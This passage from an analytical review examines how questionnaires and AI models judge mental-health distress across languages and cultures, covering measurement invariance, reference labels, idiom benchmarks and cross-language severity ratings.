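The yardstick can be faulty too. Researchers often check severity ratings against a questionnaire, and comparing groups in this way requires *measurement invariance*: people who are equally ill should get the same expected score whatever their group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes a stricter definition that Meredith published in 1993:

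F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ the person's true level, g their group and F the distribution of scores. Once we know how depressed a person is, knowing their group should not help predict their score.

An item shows *differential item functioning* when people from different groups tend to answer it differently even though they have the same level of what it measures. Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, compared 1,670 Germans without a migration background with 191 Turkish immigrants who filled in the same German form. The form is a nine-item depression questionnaire that asks how often each symptom has occurred in the past two weeks. On the item about changes in appetite, an immigrant had an even chance of ticking "nearly every day" at a depression level 1.55 standard deviations above the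 average, while a German had an even chance at 2.07. Between those levels, an immigrant and a German who were equally depressed would tend to give different answers.

The total scores were still comparable, perhaps because biases in different items cancelled out. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* likewise reports that the questionnaire worked the same way across six ethnic groups in a sample of 23,182 people in the Netherlands. A well-made questionnaire can therefore produce comparable scores even when a few items are biased, but a chatbot that receives one sentence about appetite has no other items to offset the bias.

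Other instruments have worked less consistently across cultures. *Cross‐cultural factorial validation of the Clinical Interview Schedule* (Das‐Munshi, Castro‐Costa and colleagues, 2014) compared ethnic groups in England. After adjustment for total symptom score, Bangladeshi, Indian and Pakistani respondents had about 1.8 times the odds of White British respondents of reporting more somatic symptoms, and lower odds of reporting worries. In *Measurement Invariance in the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression (CES-D) Scale*, Kato (2021) gave a 20-item depression scale in English to White Americans, White Australians, Indians, Filipinos and Singaporeans. The groups became comparable only after Kato allowed nine of the items to work differently in each group. Indians scored highest, but Kato warns that higher scores do not necessarily mean that more people would be diagnosed with depression.

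People also differ in how they use rating scales, whatever the question. Some favour the ends of a scale, others favour the middle, and others tend to agree with any statement. Psychologists call these habits *response styles*. According to *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities*, African Americans and Latinos more often choose extreme answers and Asian Americans more often choose the midpoint. Two users who both rate their despair at 8 out of 10 may therefore be in quite different states.

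Differences in how people use a rating scale can create an apparent finding. In *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024) re-analysed a survey from 45 countries in which reported experiences of love rose with economic development and then fell in the richest countries. Once they allowed for differences between countries in how often people chose the ends of the scale, the evidence for this pattern was no longer convincing.

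Correcting each user's number by nationality would be a mistake, though. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* reports that cultural group (Western, South Asian, East Asian or South-East Asian) explained 9% of the variation in how often people gave extreme answers and 11% of the variation in how often they agreed. Most of the variation was therefore between people in the same group. There is also no dependable rule about East and West, since *Cultural Bias in Parent Reports* cites research in which respondents from more collectivist settings gave extreme answers more often, not less.

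### Whose judgment is the reference label?

To judge whether a model has overestimated or underestimated someone's distress, a tester needs a reference label, most often a clinician's rating. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), one psychiatrist rated 516 English posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on a four-level scale. Two colleagues from the same hospital department rated 20 of the posts, and no two of the three psychiatrists differed by more than one level on any post. But colleagues probably share many assumptions, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a psychiatrist in Lagos or Lima would rate the posts.

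The psychiatrist's levels also represent how strong a response each post warrants, so they combine the writer's state with a threshold for acting. A model could estimate the state correctly and still be marked wrong because it used a different threshold. Grading does reveal errors that a simple flag would hide. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.860 out of 1 at separating the two higher levels from the two lower ones, but 0.395 across all four, because it put too many posts in the top level. Even the 0.860 is less impressive than it sounds, since about 65% of the posts were in the higher levels and flagging every post would have scored 0.79.

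A model's measured error can depend considerably on who labels the cases. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), an automated judge of mental-health conversations missed 2 of 13 cases (15.4%) on one safety check when scored against one rater's labels, and 1 of 18 (5.6%) when scored against another's. These counts are small, but many clinical datasets are small enough for such differences to matter.

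Clinicians may also change a diagnosis when they learn more about a patient's background. Claus, Sabbe and colleagues (2025), in *A different lens on diagnosis*, convened panels to diagnose 63 young asylum seekers in Belgium, first from standard clinical information and then with answers to the Cultural Formulation Interview. The number diagnosed with a depressive disorder fell from 28 to 10 and the number with a psychotic disorder from six to none, often because the panels diagnosed a reaction to trauma or stress instead. A model that matched the first diagnoses perfectly would greatly overestimate depression if judged against the second. Claus and colleagues had no later outcomes to show which diagnoses were right. The interview also does not always reduce diagnoses of depression. *Impact on routine psychiatric diagnostic practice*, a randomised trial in Sweden, reports that clinicians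 who used it diagnosed depression 1.61 times as often among patients whose native language was not Swedish, although the margin of error (0.91 to 2.86) included no difference.

A model can also be marked wrong for understanding an idiom, because of the instructions annotators follow. For *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a set of posts about mental health crises, annotators assigned no risk label unless a post contained clear indicators. A model that correctly recognised a veiled expression of despair could therefore be scored as overestimating the risk. An expert later reviewed the 131 of 600 test posts where the human labels differed from the answers of GPT and Claude models. If the annotators and the models had all taken an idiom literally, the expert would not have reviewed that post.

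Hospital records are no safer as a source of labels. Garg, Rao and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset of 12,759 notes from a Boston hospital in *Before the Labels*. One annotator had labelled the dataset, and a physician had checked 2.6% of the notes. Of the passages labelled as present suicidal thoughts, 27.8% contained references to the past. A system built on the dataset merged "unsure" with "negative", so it treated uncertain intent as no intent. The annotator labelled no accounts written by patients, which are nearly all that a chatbot receives.

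Members of the speaker's community can explain what a phrase means better than an outside clinician can. It is harder for them to judge from one line how severe a stranger's distress is, and they may see something a doctor could treat as ordinary sorrow. They can also disagree with the speaker, as in the Congolese study of worry.

The speaker has the best access to their own feelings and intentions, but may conceal them or use words differently from the researcher. Millner, Lee and Nock (2015), in *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors*, surveyed 1,618 people online, nearly all in the United States. Of those who said they had attempted suicide, 11.3% described something outside the standard definition. Conversely, one person who denied an attempt had taken an overdose intending to die and had lost consciousness. *Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (2026), a review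 of datasets, recommends self-reports only as a supplement to clinical assessment, though there is often no better source on a person's intent than that person.

What later happens to a speaker doesn't show whether a model misread the report, though it may seem like a more objective test. McHugh and colleagues found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed earlier. Of all the people who expressed such thoughts, 1.7% died by suicide over an average of nine years. A speaker's survival doesn't mean that a model was wrong to take such a statement seriously, and the speaker may have survived because somebody did.

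The most sensible approach is to have community members judge what the words mean, have clinicians who speak the language judge severity, and publish their disagreements.

### What each kind of test can reveal

The cheapest way to test a model in many languages is to translate English posts. *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs* (2024) describes a method in which a language model translates Reddit posts that already have severity labels, a model rates the translations, and the researchers compare its ratings with the original labels. If the ratings are consistently lower in one language, the model may be using a different prior or threshold for that language, or may understand it less well.

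A model could score full marks on such a test without knowing any Mandarin idioms of distress, because every report in it was originally written in English. A translator might use *xīnlèi* for "burnt out", but nobody in the dataset chose that word, and the label would still describe how severe an English speaker's burnout was. In terms of the formula, the test replaces P(r | s, c) for Mandarin speakers with the same quantity for Reddit users who write in English.

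Translation can also change how hard the test is. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that 34% to 63% of the items in a set of maths problems, depending on the language, functioned differently for language models in translation than in English. This happened even though the correct answer to a maths problem is the same in every language. The correct reading of a description of grief isn't fixed in that way, so if a model scores lower on translated posts, the translation may be part of the reason.

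Testing a model on reports that people wrote in their own language can reveal errors of meaning, if someone who understands the idioms labeled the reports. In *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026) tested models on eight such datasets of posts about depression or suicidal thoughts, in six languages from Arabic to Thai. They then translated the posts into English and back and repeated the test. With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o's score fell by 0.07 on every dataset, for example from 0.94 to 0.87 in Portuguese and from 0.84 to 0.77 in Spanish. Translation evidently removed something the model was using. But the effect of losing particular idioms would probably vary between languages, so such a uniform drop looks more like the result of general damage to the text.

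Native datasets are poor evidence about priors and thresholds. They differ in who wrote the posts, how many of the writers were ill, and who assigned the labels. In some of the eight, no expert was involved in the labelling. A lower score in Thai than in Arabic could come from any of these differences.

A tester can isolate the prior or the threshold by keeping the message the same and changing only its language or the place the user mentions. If a model rates "I haven't slept for a week" as more severe when the user mentions Accra than when the user mentions Ohio, the place name must have caused the difference. Changing the language is less conclusive because the translation may also change the meaning. Neither change tests knowledge of an idiom unless the message contains one whose meaning depends on the place.

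A rating that changes with the user's location may be correct, since the same words justify a higher estimate where the condition is more common. To judge this, the tester needs to know how common the condition is among people who write to chatbots in each place, and those figures are much harder to find than figures for the general population. It also helps to ask the model for a probability and a reply separately. If it gives both users a probability of 0.40 but recommends a doctor only to the one in Ohio, it is using different thresholds for recommending a doctor.

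## Do models know what local expressions of distress mean?

The most direct test comes from India. In *Lost without translation*, Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) collected answers to a question that psychiatrists routinely ask: how has your mood been for the past two weeks? They wanted answers typical of depression, normal mood, euphoric mania (elation and overactivity) and dysphoric mania (manic energy with irritability or misery).

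After removing duplicates and irrelevant answers from an online survey, the researchers had 247 phrases in 11 languages used in India, including 73 in Bengali, 66 in Hindi, 33 in Kannada and 11 in English. Some are figurative, such as the Kannada *thale tumba bisi agutte* (roughly "my head gets very hot"), which means being worked up. Many others are plain statements, such as the Hindi for "my heart is sad".

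### Sorting phrases by mood

The researchers tested embedding models, which turn a phrase into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Phrases with similar meanings should get similar numbers, so developers use these models to search documents and sort messages. The researchers used a standard method called k-means to divide the 247 embeddings into four groups of similar embeddings, without using the mood labels. If the embeddings mainly captured mood, the four groups would match the four moods.

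The researchers combined four measures of how well they matched:

Score = 0.50 × ARI + 0.40 × NMI + 0.05 × homogeneity + 0.05 × completeness

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how often the groups and the mood labels agree on whether two phrases belong together, across all pairs of phrases, rescaled so that random grouping scores about 0 and a perfect match scores 1. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much one learns about a phrase's mood from knowing its group. Homogeneity is high when each group contains only one mood, and completeness is high when each mood falls into only one group.

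| Version of the phrases | Embedding model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Native script | IndicBERT | 0.002 |
| Latin letters | gemini-001 | 0.003 |
| English, translated by Sarvam-M | gemini-001 | 0.107 |
| English, translated by Gemini 2.5 Pro | gemini-001 | 0.601 |
| English, translated by psychiatrists | gemini-001 | 0.616 |
| English, translated by psychiatrists | a smaller open model | 0.264 |
| Chinese, translated from the psychiatrists' English | Qwen3-embedding-8b | 0.671 |

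IndicBERT and Sarvam-M, two models built for Indian languages, both did badly. With IndicBERT, 31% of the phrases got the right mood label. Calling every phrase "depression" would have done about as well, since that was the correct label for 75 of the 247. Accuracy rose to 80% with Gemini's translations, 81% with the psychiatrists' and 84% after the further translation into Chinese.

### What the near-zero scores mean

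Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot represent mood in Indian languages. Their examples suggest instead that k-means sorted the phrases by language. They list 23 phrases with the label each received in native script. All six phrases in Kannada, Tamil and Malayalam were labeled normal mood, including the Tamil for "my heart hurts so much". All 17 phrases in the other languages were labeled depression, including the Bengali for "I am feeling exuberant".

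K-means separates phrases by their largest differences, and a Tamil phrase differs from a Hindi one in much more than mood. Once the phrases are translated into English, mood may be the largest difference left. The original phrases' embeddings may therefore contain information about mood that this method could not detect. Clustering the Bengali phrases and the Hindi phrases separately would have been a fairer test.

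The native-script version also contained errors. A program had converted the phrases people typed in Latin letters, and it turned the Hindi *mann* ("mind" or "heart") into a word meaning "respect". Many Indian users type in romanized text. That version had no such errors, but models scored no better on it.

A perfect score was impossible because some phrases have more than one label. The Hindi *thik nahi hai*, "it hasn't been good", appears under both depression and dysphoric mania, and "it's been very good" appears under both normal mood and euphoric mania. "I don't know" counts as dysphoric mania. A psychiatrist would distinguish these patients by how they spoke and behaved, so 81% may be close to the best anyone could do from the words alone.

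The Gemini 2.5 Pro result is the most informative for chatbots because Gemini is a chat model. The researchers told it to preserve the emotional content when it translated, and its translations were almost as easy to sort by mood as the psychiatrists', with a gap in accuracy of two or three phrases. It could not have done this without some knowledge of how people express mood in Bengali or Hindi. So in 2025 at least one widely available chat model could already convey the mood of most of these phrases, even though embedding the originals directly gave useless groups.

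That still doesn't show that Gemini understands idioms of distress. Someone who translates "my heart is sad" word for word preserves the mood without knowing any idiom, and "my heart hurts so much" works equally well in Tamil and English. The phrases were also mostly second-hand. Of the survey's 254 unique answers, 228 came from self-described mental health professionals reporting how patients typically reply. Patients themselves may well say more unusual things. Nobody asked Gemini to respond to a person who had used one of the phrases.

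The success of the Chinese version is harder to interpret. Shivaprakash and colleagues attribute it to the deep knowledge of Chinese in the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. But they used Qwen's embedding model only on the Chinese text and the other embedding models only on the rest, so the improvement could come from the embedding model and have nothing to do with Chinese. The choice of embedding model matters, since the psychiatrists' English scored 0.616 with one and 0.264 with another.

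### Why idioms are hard for models

Other researchers have tested models on idioms in general. Linguists use "idiom" for a phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words, such as "kick the bucket". Some idioms of distress fit this definition, but others, such as "thinking too much", are roughly literal.

In Quebec, people say *attache ta tuque avec de la broche*, "fasten your woolly hat with wire", to mean that someone should brace for what is coming. Nobody could confidently work this out from the words. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) asked 111 models to pick the right definition out of ten for 4,633 idioms from Quebec and 4,938 from France. Of these models, 73 did significantly worse on the Quebec idioms and ten did significantly better, although nearly all of those ten were poor at both. The 43 models designed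 to reason step by step had no advantage. The researchers argue that this is because reasoning cannot supply the meaning of an idiom the model has never learned.

The second difficulty is a lack of examples. Eight of the models had extra training in French, and none of them was among the best. Most of the eight had been trained on text written in France or machine-translated from English, which contains few Quebec expressions. The 27 models that scored above 80% on both Quebec expressions and single Quebec words were mostly versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, whose developers train them on far more text. That text may have included the websites where the researchers found their idioms, in which case the answers were in the models' training data. The researchers had no human scores for comparison, so it is unclear whether a Parisian would do better than the models.

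Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Understanding*, measured this lack of exposure more directly by asking 22 models to supply the missing last word of well-known proverbs. On average, the models completed 75% of the English proverbs but only 11% of the Arabic ones. When they had to choose between two explanations of a proverb, however, they were right 87% of the time for Arabic and 91% for English. A model can therefore often work out what a saying means without having memorised it. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), a study of idioms in six languages, also found that models combine what they remember about an idiom with what they can infer from its parts.

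A third difficulty is that the literal meaning is often plausible. Advice to fasten a hat with wire is odd enough to suggest a figure of speech. Expressions of distress are often harder to recognize as figurative, because people really do have tight chests and tired hearts. *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) gives the example "my head dey heavy", which may express low mood but could just as well describe a headache.

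### Recognising a meaning and explaining it

How competent models appear depends heavily on the format of the test. Attia and colleagues also collected Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949 and studied 150 of the more familiar ones more closely. Given an idiom and two explanations, the 22 models picked the correct explanation 78.5% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each reached 95.3%. When the models also saw a sentence containing the idiom, the average rose to 89.2%.

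Models did worse at using idioms than at understanding them. Given a sentence and two idioms, they picked the one that fitted 64.5% of the time, 14 points lower. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 85.3%. This matters less for interpreting a user than for replying in the user's own idiom, which a chatbot seldom needs to do.

Writing an explanation is closer to what a chatbot has to do, since users do not supply two possible interpretations to choose from. Claude 3.5 Sonnet again came first on this task, but its explanations of idioms averaged only 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average for all models was 2.19. Another language model graded the explanations, and humans who checked a sample gave slightly lower marks.

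Sakhawat, Parveen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result for Bengali in *When Words Don't Mean What They Say*. They asked 30 models to explain 100 idioms as an ordinary Bengali speaker from Bangladesh would understand them. Linguists had picked idioms that are common in conversation but have subtle meanings, and the models saw them without a sentence for context. Five linguists scored every answer from 0 (complete misunderstanding) to 5 (precise and complete explanation), with 1 for a purely literal reading. No model earned half of the available points, while 15 Bangladeshi school and university students, answering the same questions without the internet, earned 83.4%.

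| Model | Share of points | Perfect answers | Complete misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.6% | 38 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.6% | 30 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.6% | 23 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2% | 18 | 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8% | 10 | 72 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13.6% | 8 | 83 |

These percentages are scores, not the share of idioms that a model understood. Gemini's 47.6% comes from 38 perfect answers, 46 that scored zero and only 16 in between. Because a literal reading earned a point, the 46 zeros must have been wrong in some other way, such as an invented meaning. For a user in distress, an invented meaning could be worse than a literal one, because a chatbot that takes a "heavy head" literally will at least ask about the head, and the user can correct it.

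The list also leaves out the strongest models of its time. It includes the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but no large Claude 4 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not Gemini 2.5 Pro, which translated the Indian mood phrases well. A score of 47.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well the best model available to a Bengali speaker in early 2026 would have done, and even weaker evidence of how well current models would do.

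### When the literal meaning is the right one

Newer models have a different weakness. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects for *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. For most idioms, native speakers wrote one sentence that used the phrase figuratively and another that used it literally. The models had to choose among the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning and two wrong answers.

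In 12 languages and dialects with relatively little digital text, including Tamil, Yoruba and Moroccan Arabic, the two strongest models interpreted figurative uses of idioms much more accurately than literal ones. GPT-5.2 got 86.7% of the figurative uses right but only 58.9% of the literal ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94.8% and 52.9%. The gap was even wider for Chinese, Japanese and Russian, where GPT-5.2 got 97.0% of the figurative uses right and 35.2% of the literal ones. GPT-5.2 also did best on idioms from these three languages when they appeared without context. The better a model does on an idiom without context, the more likely it seems to be to interpret a speaker's use of it as figurative.

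A model that knows the "tired heart" idiom might therefore miss that a woman is describing palpitations, which is the opposite of the error one might expect. The test probably exaggerates this risk, though, because its question, "What does the phrase mean?", sounds like a request for a dictionary definition even when the sentence is literal. The models also had more context in a dialogue than in a single sentence. In the 12 languages with little text, GPT-5.2's accuracy across literal and figurative uses rose from 68.5% to 77.1% when the idiom appeared in a dialogue. A chatbot that asks a question or two before interpreting a phrase would get some of the same benefit.

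Models also still read some idioms literally. In *G-IdiomAlign*, Ye, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models an idiom in one language and asked them to choose its equivalent in another from four options. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 65.2%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 51.5%. The most common mistake was to choose the word-for-word translation, especially when the answer had to be in a language other than English or Chinese.

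The two results are compatible because the tasks are different. A model may know what an idiom means and still translate it word for word. A chatbot could reply sensibly in Mandarin to a woman who says her heart is tired, then write "patient reports tired heart" in an English summary for her doctor.

Ye and colleagues also asked the small model Qwen3-8B to produce an equivalent idiom itself, with and without a short English definition of the original. The definition raised the number of correct answers from 53 to 123 out of 189 and reduced literal translations from 60 to six. Most of the literal errors therefore came from not knowing, or not using, the idiom's meaning, and a glossary could prevent them if it included the phrase.

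### The same situation, different feelings

People often describe what happened to them and leave the listener to infer how they feel. The feeling a situation usually provokes differs between cultures. For instance, white lanterns suggest mourning to many East Asians but can look peaceful or festive to people elsewhere.

*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark built from such situations. Its text-only part has 1,166 short scenarios in each of seven languages, and a model must choose which of 14 emotions the person would feel. At least five native speakers judged each scenario in each language, and the majority's choice became the correct answer for that language. The correct answer for the same scenario can therefore differ between Arabic and Spanish.

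Of 17 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average, 47.3%, followed by GPT-4o with 46.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.8% in English but only 29.6% in Japanese. Models generally chose intense emotions such as surprise or anger too often and quiet ones too rarely. In Japanese, they chose sadness or embarrassment far too rarely. The shortfall was about 20% of all Japanese scenarios, and no other language had a comparable one.

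These results concern what a model expects users to feel before it reads their message (the prior in Bayes' rule), rather than what it takes a phrase to mean. If a model expects Japanese users to be angry or surprised when they are more likely to be quietly sad, an ambiguous sentence may not correct that expectation. Someone who writes only that their family did not come for the holiday might then get a reply about resentment when they were feeling lonely. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues did not test messages in which people described their own feelings.

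The low scores also reflect how the researchers chose the scenarios. They had three language models answer first, discarded every scenario that got the same answer in all languages, and kept those with the greatest differences. Accuracy should be much higher on everyday situations that people in most cultures would feel much the same about. A typical native speaker wouldn't score 100% either, because the correct answer is the one most people chose, and some people always disagree with the majority.

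English helped, as it did with the Indian mood phrases. When Dai and colleagues varied the instruction language for two open models, English worked best. On Japanese scenarios with pictures, Gemma 3 27B scored 44.1% with English instructions and 30.5% with Japanese ones. The scenarios were the same, so a lack of knowledge about how Japanese people feel can't fully explain the model's failure in Japanese.

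### From idioms to distress

A model that does well on idiom tests may still misjudge distress, because the tests treat each phrase as having one correct meaning in its context. The Dhaka men's "tension" covers a wide range of severity, but a collection of Bengali idioms would not include it, since it is an English word that looks easy to understand. A model could also define the Bambara *dusukasi* correctly and still miss the difference between feeling it and having it.

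The way researchers collect idioms probably makes models look more knowledgeable about distress than they are. The Bengali, Egyptian and Quebec idioms came largely from dictionaries and other published collections, so a model may have been trained on their definitions. Many idioms of distress have no published definition. Famous ones, such as *hwabyung* and *kufungisisa*, appear in psychiatric manuals and hundreds of papers, so a model's success with them is weak evidence that it understands less documented idioms.

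In other respects, the tests are harder than real conversations. Sakhawat's linguists chose idioms for their subtle meanings, and the models received them without context. A user who says that her heart is tired usually also describes what has been happening in her life, and Attia et al. and Almheiri et al. both found that context helps.

One of the Egyptian tests is more relevant to distress because models had to judge whether idioms were positive, negative or neutral. Three native speakers labelled 150 idioms this way, and all three agreed on 104. On those 104, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the speakers 85.6% of the time, and no model did better. When the models saw an explanation of each idiom instead of the idiom itself, their average accuracy rose by 22 points. They were evidently much better at judging whether a meaning was good or bad than at working out what an idiom meant. Even a correct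 "negative" label doesn't distinguish annoyance from despair.

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in any of these tests, and OpenAI has since replaced it. It and Gemini 2.5 Pro already recognised figurative meanings well in languages with little digital text, so current models probably know most idioms that appear in dictionaries. Whether they know unwritten idioms is an open question. To answer it, researchers would have to collect phrases directly from people in distress instead of from books.

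## Do models rate the same distress differently in different languages?

*Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) tests whether language affects how a model rates the severity of distress. Xu and Hu gave the same posts in English and Chinese to GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Their developers have since replaced both models.

### The same posts in English and Chinese

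The posts came from an English dataset that sorts social media posts into four levels of depression: minimal, mild, moderate and severe. Xu and Hu translated them with DeepL, a commercial translation service, used GPT-4.1 to check that the translations kept the meaning, and checked a sample by hand. Each model rated every post 30 times in each language, with instructions in the same language as the post, and Xu and Hu used the most frequent answer as the rating. Judging by the published counts and rates, they used about 1,000 posts.

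| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Average error, in levels | +0.29 | +0.21 | +0.49 | +0.45 |

Accuracy hardly differed between English and Chinese, but both models underestimated distress more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated it in 43 posts only in Chinese and in 11 only in English, while Qwen3 did so in 46 and 17 posts, respectively. GPT-4o also overestimated distress in 38 posts only in English and in 19 only in Chinese, whereas Qwen3 overestimated it in 36 posts in each language alone.

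On average, both models rated the Chinese posts as less severe than the English ones, but still as more severe than their reference labels. Xu and Hu's conclusion that Chinese prompts cause systematic underestimation is therefore true only relative to English. The drop still matters because it was largest for posts labelled moderate or severe, where a lower rating makes a system more likely to overlook someone who needs help.

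The effect of language was also small compared with the models' other errors. It added about 30 underestimates per 1,000 posts, while each model got more than 550 wrong in either language. In English, Qwen3's average error was 0.19 of a level larger than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's ratings fell by less than half that amount, 0.08 of a level, in Chinese. The choice of model could therefore affect a user's rating more than the language they write in.

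Two further checks mostly supported the result. The difference remained when Xu and Hu removed the opening sentence that told the models to act as a text classifier. When they translated the posts with Google's service instead of DeepL, Qwen3 still underestimated more posts only in Chinese (33) than only in the other language (10). For GPT-4o, the gap narrowed to 24 against 15, so DeepL's wording may have caused some of the original difference.

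Neither check addressed a mismatch between the English and Chinese instructions. The English definition of "severe" includes clear thoughts of suicide. The Chinese definition instead requires a clear suicidal intention, a plan or recent self-harm, and it places mild suicidal thoughts under "moderate". If someone wrote that they often think about killing themselves but have no plan, a model that followed the instructions exactly might rate the post severe in English and moderate in Chinese. This would lower the Chinese ratings near the top of the scale, where they fell most.

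A researcher could easily test how much the definitions matter by correcting them, or by giving the models the Chinese posts with the English instructions. Until someone does, the experiment shows that the Chinese version of the whole task produced lower ratings, but not that the models take distress less seriously when people express it in Chinese. The posts also contained no Chinese idioms of distress, because English speakers wrote them all.

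### Does stigma explain the lower ratings?

Xu and Hu suspected that the models had absorbed different attitudes to mental illness from Chinese and English text. They gave both models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure *stigma*, the shame and negative beliefs attached to a condition. The questions covered public attitudes, the respondent's own attitudes, the shame of seeking help and health workers' attitudes.

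GPT-4o's answers showed more stigma in Chinese than in English on all seven measures. On a ten-item scale about seeking help, with items such as whether seeing a therapist would make one feel inadequate, it averaged 2.33 out of 5 in English and 2.86 in Chinese, equivalent to raising about five of the ten answers by one point. On another measure, the difference was only 0.05 on a seven-point scale, and it disappeared when the researchers made the model's answers more random. Qwen3 showed more stigma in Chinese on six measures and no difference on the seventh.

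The statistical tests make these differences look more certain than they are. The researchers asked each question 100 times with randomness set to zero, so the repeated answers were probably almost identical, but the tests treated them as separate observations. Some of the questions also asked what "most people" believe. A higher score on those may accurately describe public opinion in China, where surveys have found considerable stigma, and is weak evidence of how the model itself will treat a depressed user.

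In another test, the models read conversations about Avery, a fictional person with a mental health problem, and judged whether the participant's remarks were stigmatising. GPT-4o recognised 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 recognised 54.7% in English and 44.1% in Chinese. Xu and Hu attribute the lower rates in Chinese to a stricter threshold. But a stricter threshold should also reduce false alarms, and their figures imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 2.5% of the harmless conversations in English and 3.0% in Chinese. For GPT-4o, the drop looks more like a weaker ability to tell stigmatising conversations from harmless ones, although there were only a dozen or so false alarms in each language.

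The same two models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese and also rated depression lower in Chinese. This suggests a link but doesn't establish one, because everything else about the text changed with the language. It also isn't obvious which way stigma should push a severity rating. Someone who finds depression shameful might hesitate to call a post severe, while someone who thinks depressed people are dangerous might do so too readily. To show a link, a researcher would have to change a model's attitudes while keeping the language the same, and see whether its severity ratings changed.

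### Six communities in one country

A user and a reader can differ in more than language. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) compared models with people from the communities whose posts the models rated. The researchers collected 1,198 English posts from Reddit forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. In total, 321 people made 9,587 judgments of whether a post expressed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress.

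At least four members of the relevant group and four outsiders judged each post. Only the members knew which forum it came from. A statistical method combined each group's judgments, giving less weight to inconsistent raters, and the members' combined judgment became the reference label.

Members sometimes saw distress that outsiders missed. When a pregnant woman joked that her baby would burst out of her as in the film *Alien*, mothers rated her distress as moderate or worse, while outsiders saw none. In other cases, outsiders saw more distress. Veterans rated a post about the terror of Fourth of July fireworks as "mild" because they knew the experience was common, while outsiders gave it the highest rating. In a random subset of veterans' posts, outsiders inferred a request for support 86% of the time and veterans 63% of the time, though the difference narrowly missed significance after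 correction for multiple comparisons.

On average, however, membership mattered little. Individual members agreed with their community's label 82.3% of the time and individual outsiders 80.5%. The outsiders' combined judgments were too high about as often as they were too low, whereas most of the models leaned one way:

| Reader | Matched the community | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, combined | 63% | 18% | 19% |
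| Olmo-3-7B | 54% | 42% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 59% | 33% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 62% | 19% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 10% | 34% |

Olmo, Ministral and Qwen are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They were right 31–44% of the time on posts where the community saw no distress or mild distress, mostly because they rated the distress too high. On posts that the community rated moderate or worse, they were right 85% of the time on average.

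GPT-5 was balanced overall but had a similar problem at the lower end. It overestimated distress in about half of the posts in which the community saw none, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro (48%). Claude Opus 4 did so in only 21.5%. On posts that the community called mild, Claude underestimated distress 33.6% of the time and overestimated it 12.5% of the time.

Aquilina and colleagues call the models' tendency to rate distress too high an inflated distress prior. Their experiment can't show whether the cause is a wrong prior, a misreading of the text, or a wrong threshold, but some of the models' explanations suggest misreading. One person wrote of an "existential crisis" because her partners said they did not feel needed. Her community called it mild, but Qwen3 gave it the highest rating and cited the phrase as evidence of profound distress. However, a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached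 its answer.

The way the posts were selected made overestimates of distress more common. The researchers had used keywords and another language model to find posts that seemed likely to express distress, which favours emotional language. On 240 posts drawn at random before this step, Gemini's ratings were too high 19% of the time, compared with 29% on the selected posts, and Olmo's were too high 38% of the time, compared with 42%. Claude still rated distress too low more often (30%) than too high (6%).

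All the raters were English-speaking adults living in the United States. The results therefore concern communities within one country and don't show which way the models would err elsewhere. Even for English posts on a single website, three of the leading models of 2025 leaned in three different ways, so the claim that models overestimate distress is too broad.

### Telling a model whose post it is

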